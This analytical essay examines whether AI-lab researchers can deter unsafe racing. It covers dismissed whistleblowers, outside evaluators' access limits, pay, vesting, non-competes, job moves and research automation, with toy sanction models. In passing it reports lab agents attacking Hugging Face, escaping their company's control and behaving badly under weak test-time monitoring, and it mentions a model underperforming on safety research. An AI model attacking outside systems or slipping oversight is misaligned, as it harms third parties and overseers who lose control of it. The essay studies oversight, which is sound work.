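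The three researchers dismissed in 2026 responded much faster and more openly, publishing a joint letter about a week after losing their jobs. OpenAI's standard exit agreement still banned criticism of the company in April 2024, but OpenAI dropped the ban the following month. That change may have made the 2026 letter easier to write, which would be a small example of one campaign over secrecy helping people in the next.

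### Reactions among staff, in Congress and in court

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but frightened employees would be unlikely to confirm it under their own names. OpenAI's leaders tried to reassure staff. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI added in its public note that it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

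Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded to the first reports by saying, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November, though as members of the minority party they could not compel a reply. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

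The lawmakers' letter contains a real example of a low p. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Researchers at other labs could not have reacted to this until after the attack. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI also left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

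The three researchers do not appear to have sued. Whistleblower law probably would not have helped them much, since it mostly protects reports to officials or managers, and the disputed conversations were with non-profits.

California's suit against OpenAI in mid-November concerned the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which the company lost control of its agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents and of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it has engaged constructively with the state. No court has tested these allegations.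 If they are accurate, even a government with subpoena powers has struggled to learn what OpenAI employees already know.

### Whether outside evaluators can restore the chance of discovery

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is the best evidence that outside evaluators can help. METR and Redwood Research obtained information from one lab and published a report showing how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at another lab, Anthropic, told the Journal that reading the report was "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". He resigned days later in a public protest that the report had helped to prompt.

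To see how much evaluators would have to contribute, suppose secrecy has cut the chance that staff reveal a breach to 0.4. If evaluators would independently reveal it with probability e, then

p = 1 − 0.6 × (1 − e)

The sanction deters the lab again once e exceeds one sixth. Returning p to 0.8 would require an e of two thirds.

Evaluators can reveal a breach only if it falls within what they are allowed to examine, they notice it, and the lab lets them publish enough to make it clear. If the chances of these three conditions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, then e is 0.2 and the expected sanction is 1.04, barely above the threshold. If employees are too afraid to point evaluators towards the problem, the chance of noticing it might fall to 0.25. Then e is 0.1, the expected sanction is 0.92, and the lab does better by racing. Wang expressed a similar worry, that employees would be "too afraid to tell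 the auditors what's really going on".

The contracts OpenAI signed in November do little to remove that fear. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees talk to each other. OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

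The terms for Transluce, which will start work in early December, limit publication more severely. They let Transluce examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but bar it from publishing results about such models. One of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so evidence of similar behaviour could fall under this ban. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may be able to fix a problem, but researchers at other labs cannot penalise OpenAI for a breach known only to its board.

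Transluce has also kept some independence. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, and it will report which requests for access the company refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential. Such reports make it harder for a lab to conceal that it has withheld something. But if a lab refuses many requests for good commercial reasons, its refusal of an embarrassing one may not stand out.

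Evaluators also have a reason to stay on good terms with the lab. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, and OpenAI will decide how much access it gets. Unlike an employee who resigns after finding a problem, an evaluator still needs the lab's permission to look for the next one.

OpenAI could reduce fear among its staff without giving up any secrets. The three researchers asked it for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. A list of approved employees is one such rule, but it protects only the people OpenAI has chosen, who may not include someone with something awkward to report.

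## Pay, job moves and the automation of research

An employee who talks to an evaluator without permission risks her job, and at a frontier lab that can mean losing shares worth millions of dollars. But labs pay so much because they need people like her, and a rival would probably hire her within weeks. High pay may therefore weaken or strengthen researchers' power over their employers. Researchers would lose that power if labs could fully automate their work.

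### The hiring contest of 2025

In the summer of 2025 Meta, which had fallen behind its rivals, began recruiting for a new unit called Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg often made offers in person to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though one researcher who moved to Meta denied that he and his colleagues had received that much. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) puts packages for the most sought-after researchers in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

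The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million from Meta and then accepted about $250 million over four years. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, refused a package from Meta that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. The largest sums are maximums that depend on how long the recruit stays and on the company's share price.

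Tulloch joined Meta within months of his refusal (Renbarger and Weber, 2026, *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*). Meta also hired Shengjia Zhao from OpenAI and Daniel Gross from Safe Superintelligence, the lab Gross had founded with Ilya Sutskever. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz from Thinking Machines. Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, saying this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He added that his staff were staying anyway.

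### Which labs gained researchers

The venture capital firm SignalFire measured how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later, and TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the results. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives the number of hires for each departure, as counted by Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies.

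| Lab | Still there after two years | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| **Google DeepMind** | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| **OpenAI** | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| **Meta** | 64% | 3 (2025) |

The retention figures stop before Meta's recruiting drive, so they cannot show how many people a very large offer would tempt. The hiring ratios make fast-growing labs look better at keeping staff than they are. If a lab's headcount grows by a fraction g in a year and it hires r people for each one who leaves, the fraction of its original staff who leave is g / (r − 1). Zeki found annual growth of about 97 per cent at OpenAI, which gives departures of about 21 per cent, and about 152 per cent at Anthropic, which gives departures of about 7 per cent. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, but they suggest that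 Anthropic is better at keeping its researchers, even allowing for its faster growth.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. The ratio for Google DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. SignalFire had expected some of this, because Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger, long-serving team. According to Zeki, 25 per cent of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

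These figures do not show why people moved. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan about cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the race and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. They did not mention safety. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that DeepMind's decline coincided with its stricter rules on publishing research. Some researchers may have penalised the company for abandoning a scientific norm, but too much else changed at the same time to be sure.

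### Vesting, share sales and stock-market listings

Frontier labs pay researchers partly in shares that vest over several years. A researcher who receives $8 million of shares that vest evenly over four years would lose $6 million if she resigned after one year and $2 million if she resigned after three. A lab can keep the loss high by granting her more shares before the first ones have all vested. Curi reports that the most sought-after researchers have obtained favourable vesting schedules, which presumably let them keep more of their shares if they leave early.

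Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, so employees usually wait for a sale that the company arranges, as OpenAI employees did in 2023. They have good reason to avoid a scandal until the sale is over. A company that controls who may take part in the sale also has power over former employees.

A stock-market listing gradually removes that power. Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). About 5,300 employees reportedly held shares worth $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each (Compton, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, 2026). Early employees surely own far more than recent recruits.

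Dina (2026) reports in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* that Anthropic staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading. A lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling too soon after a listing, covers the rest. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, holders of less than 0.5 per cent of the company can start selling more from 15 December, and insiders may be free to sell about 22 per cent of the locked shares by early May 2027. The seven co-founders must keep most of their shares for a year.

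A lock-up delays sales but does not normally require anyone to stay in the job. An Anthropic researcher can therefore resign and keep the shares that have vested, losing only the rest. (Jacob Coxon has pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*. He presumably means his OpenAI shares, since he gave up his Anthropic ones by resigning.)

Speaking out about safety may now cost employees more. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so investors were already nervous. If a safety warning lowered the price by 10 per cent, the average employee would lose about $4.4 million on paper. The person who gave the warning would lose money too, and colleagues who could not yet sell might resent the warning.

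But a listing also brings some legal protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. It would probably protect a researcher who discovers that her employer has lied to investors about its safeguards and tells a manager or a federal agency, but not if she tells only a newspaper. OpenAI was still preparing its own listing in October, so its employees had neither a public market for their shares nor this protection.

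### Non-compete clauses and notice periods

California makes it easy for researchers to change jobs. State law voids nearly all contracts that forbid people to work for a competitor, and since 2024 this has included contracts signed outside the state. A researcher in San Francisco can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday, provided she does not take trade secrets with her.

British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. An employer can also put someone on "garden leave", paying her through her notice period while keeping her away from work. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used six-month non-competes for many staff in Britain who worked on its Gemini models, and year-long ones for some senior researchers. Google said it used them selectively.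 Nando de Freitas, who had left DeepMind and worked at Microsoft, wrote that someone from the lab contacted him every week "in despair" about how to escape. Fortune (2025) also lists strict non-competes and high pay among the ways companies were trying to keep researchers.

A year away from frontier research is a serious loss in a field that changes this fast, even on full pay, so a threat to join a rival is less credible in London than in San Francisco. But a non-compete does not usually stop a researcher from joining a university or a non-profit that evaluates models, so it is less of an obstacle if she wants to leave the industry in protest. Garden leave is more of a problem for her, because she is still an employee and owes the company loyalty. If she criticises the company publicly during that time, she may breach her contract.

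Restrictions of this kind may also deter recruits. According to Nolan, DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Competition from richer or more fashionable employers probably explains most of the decline, but a researcher with several offers has a reason to avoid the employer that is hardest to leave.

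### How high pay affects the sanction

In the earlier example, the expected sanction was 0.8 × 0.25 × 8 = 1.6. Suppose pay rises sharply. Researchers have more to lose, and the share willing to act drops to 0.15. But the lab is paying more because it depends on them more, so L rises to 12:

C = 0.8 × 0.15 × 12 = 1.44

The sanction is slightly weaker but still exceeds 1, so it still deters the lab. With L at 12, it would fail only if the share willing to act dropped below about 10 per cent.

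DeepMind's history suggests money can lower that share. Lovely recounts that in 2014 its founders turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much as Google's, because Zuckerberg would not agree to an independent ethics board. In 2017 they tried to break away from Google. Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and the founders stayed. The raise may not have been the only reason, since leaving would also have meant giving up Google's computers.

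Whether L rises with pay is less certain. Renbarger and Weber are unsure whether the offers reflect how much a few people are worth or just the extraordinary valuations of a bubble. An offer also reflects what a researcher is worth to the company making it, which may be more than her employer would lose if she left. Meta was trying to catch up and could gain years of experience by hiring one researcher from OpenAI, which would still have her colleagues and notes.

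Very high pay can also make researchers more independent of their employers, an effect the calculation leaves out. Someone with $40 million in vested shares does not need next year's salary and can afford to resign, work for a non-profit or pay a lawyer. Leaving may also make it easier to speak. Mowshowitz observes that people who give interviews about the risk of extinction are usually former lab employees, because current ones face cultural pressure or need permission. Anthropic's listing may therefore produce more critics among its early staff, while making recent recruits more careful because most of their shares have not vested.

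### The dispute over OpenAI's political spending

Curi's account is the best recent evidence on whether highly paid researchers still confront their employers. She describes a small group at OpenAI and other labs who clash with executives over policy and are hard to dismiss because so few people can do their jobs. An investor in OpenAI told her that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep top researchers. Wiblin similarly argues that companies give way because they fear losing talent.

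The clearest case concerns Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposes strict regulation of AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, employees pressed the company's head of global affairs to explain its links with the group at a tense meeting in May 2026. On 1 June OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the super PAC. Lovely reports that the company's chief strategy officer had previewed the post to staff. Transformer then found that the director of an allied group had named OpenAI as a funder, which OpenAI denied.

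In September Brockman abandoned a plan to give the super PAC another $25 million. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes an internal message in which he wrote that it had "become so much of a distraction for people here". The message is good evidence of staff influence, because he had little reason to exaggerate it. Representative Greg Casar credited progressive politicians instead, saying "the pressure is working". Both may have contributed, since Brockman also complained that the group kept reflecting on the company.

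The evidence that employees changed OpenAI's position on state laws is weaker. Employees told Curi that they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with legislators. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Its spokesperson acknowledged a lot of internal debate but said the company's positions ultimately came from what it was seeing in its own technology. Other sources told Curi that executives were responding to public hostility and safety incidents, and that they expected some regulation and wanted to shape it in their favour.

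This explanation fits the timing at least as well. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which would have given the company reason to support an audit bill even if none of its researchers cared. Staff pressure may still have influenced which bills it supported and how soon.

OpenAI also gave up very little. Ending the donations saved Brockman money, and the first $25 million stayed with the group, which was spending on at least 48 congressional races in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Even a small sanction can stop something that brings a company little benefit, but it would take a far larger one to delay a major model. The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, which she took as a sign that its tolerance of dissent had limits.

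### Whether job moves spread safety norms

Researchers carry technical knowledge between labs. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on China's hiring contest, describes companies buying "recipes", the choices of data, model size and training method that recruits have learned through expensive experiments. One recruiter estimated that only about 200 people in China could lead training at the largest scale. Some candidates reveal their employer's methods during job interviews.

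A safety norm may not move between firms as easily as technical knowledge does. The new employer wants that knowledge and puts the recruit to work using it, but may not want to adopt a practice that delays its releases. A recruit who argues for such a practice needs authority or allies. Shengjia Zhao had authority when he signed the Pacing the Frontier statement as Meta's chief scientist, a year after leaving OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, helped persuade others to report on whether their models' reasoning was readable. Neither case shows that an ordinary engineer could do the same.

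The direction of movement matters too. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers, of whom 170 would act against a breach. With p at 0.8 and L at 8, each lab faces a sanction of 1.09 and holds back. If 40 of the 170 move from Lab A to Lab B, and both labs still employ 1,000 people, the sanctions become:

Lab A: 0.8 × 0.13 × 8 = 0.83

Lab B: 0.8 × 0.21 × 8 = 1.34

Lab B was already holding back, so the extra pressure doesn't change what it does, but Lab A now does better by racing. If the same 40 people moved back, that would restore the balance.

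Actual job moves seem closer to the harmful direction, because Anthropic gains researchers from its rivals and already had the highest share of staff who signed the July statement. If many of them join out of caution, they strengthen the norm where it was already strongest and weaken it at OpenAI and DeepMind. Jeff Dean's departure from Google in August may have had a similar effect. He left to found a start-up, and nothing suggests he did so over safety, but Google's employees lost an executive who had publicly supported Anthropic's position on military AI.

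Moves between labs make a joint letter or a coordinated refusal easier to arrange, because people who have worked at two labs know whom to call at each. This helps much less with Chinese labs because, as Fortune (2026) reports, they do not compete for the same pool of people.

### AI systems that do researchers' work

Lovely argues that researchers' power is near its peak because they are building systems to replace themselves. Once AI can do all AI research, companies can replace their most expensive employees with chips. Astral Codex Ten warns that this could start making researchers obsolete as soon as 2027. Lovely thought in the spring that it would not happen until after the end of 2026.

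The labs report rapid automation of their own work. Anthropic claimed in a June essay that Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, compared with low single digits before February 2025. In September Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" that could complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

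Both companies reported all of these figures themselves, and both benefit from appearing to lead. Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of the work Claude had led. OpenAI says people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and that people still set the research priorities.

Outside evidence suggests that AI will replace researchers more slowly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, and labs have released stronger models since.

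The labs also kept hiring. According to Zeki's figures, research and engineering staff roughly doubled each year at OpenAI and grew even faster at Anthropic. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) found that, since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the share of research engineers among all engineers had grown by 28 per cent and the share of machine-learning engineers by 39 per cent. SignalFire invests in technology companies, and a rising share does not always mean more jobs. Even so, companies do not usually compete this hard for workers they expect to replace within months. But hiring is a poor guide to the longer term, because a lab may need more people to build the system that eventually replaces them.

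Beginners are already in a weaker position. SignalFire reports that large technology companies were hiring about 65 per cent fewer new graduates than in 2019, while senior engineers took on wider responsibilities. If frontier labs do the same, losing an experienced researcher will hurt them more, but fewer young people will join the community expected to uphold safety norms.

AI can do a large share of the work without removing an equal share of the loss. If Claude writes 80 per cent of the code but people still have to choose the experiments and catch the mistakes, a walkout could stop nearly all useful research. L might even rise, since each person would be directing more work. It falls only when the lab can make progress without its researchers.

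If automation reaches that stage and halves L from 8 to 4, the original sanction of 1.6 drops to 0.8 and the lab does better by racing. The sanction fails once L drops below 5, so the lab can escape it by replacing less than half of what its researchers contribute. If higher pay had first reduced s to 0.15 and raised L to 12, halving L would leave a sanction of only 0.72.

In November, after METR reported on how fast AI was accelerating AI research, many people moved up their estimates of when this might happen. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #194* that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo now expects AI to begin improving itself explosively in 2027. Mowshowitz takes that possibility seriously but thinks many people changed their forecasts too much, and he advises readers to prepare for a fairly normal 2029 as well. He also reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If that persists,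 labs will need safety researchers for longer than other staff, although a safety team can do little to slow a lab that no longer needs anyone else.

Researchers who expect to lose their leverage have a reason to use it soon, and to seek concessions that will last without it. Google could delete its 2018 pledge on weapons because only its employees were holding it to the pledge. A law or an outside evaluator with a guaranteed right of access would still constrain a lab that had automated its research. Lovely doubts that staff can dissuade the companies from automation, because it is what the companies want most, but he thinks staff still have a lot of influence over military contracts.
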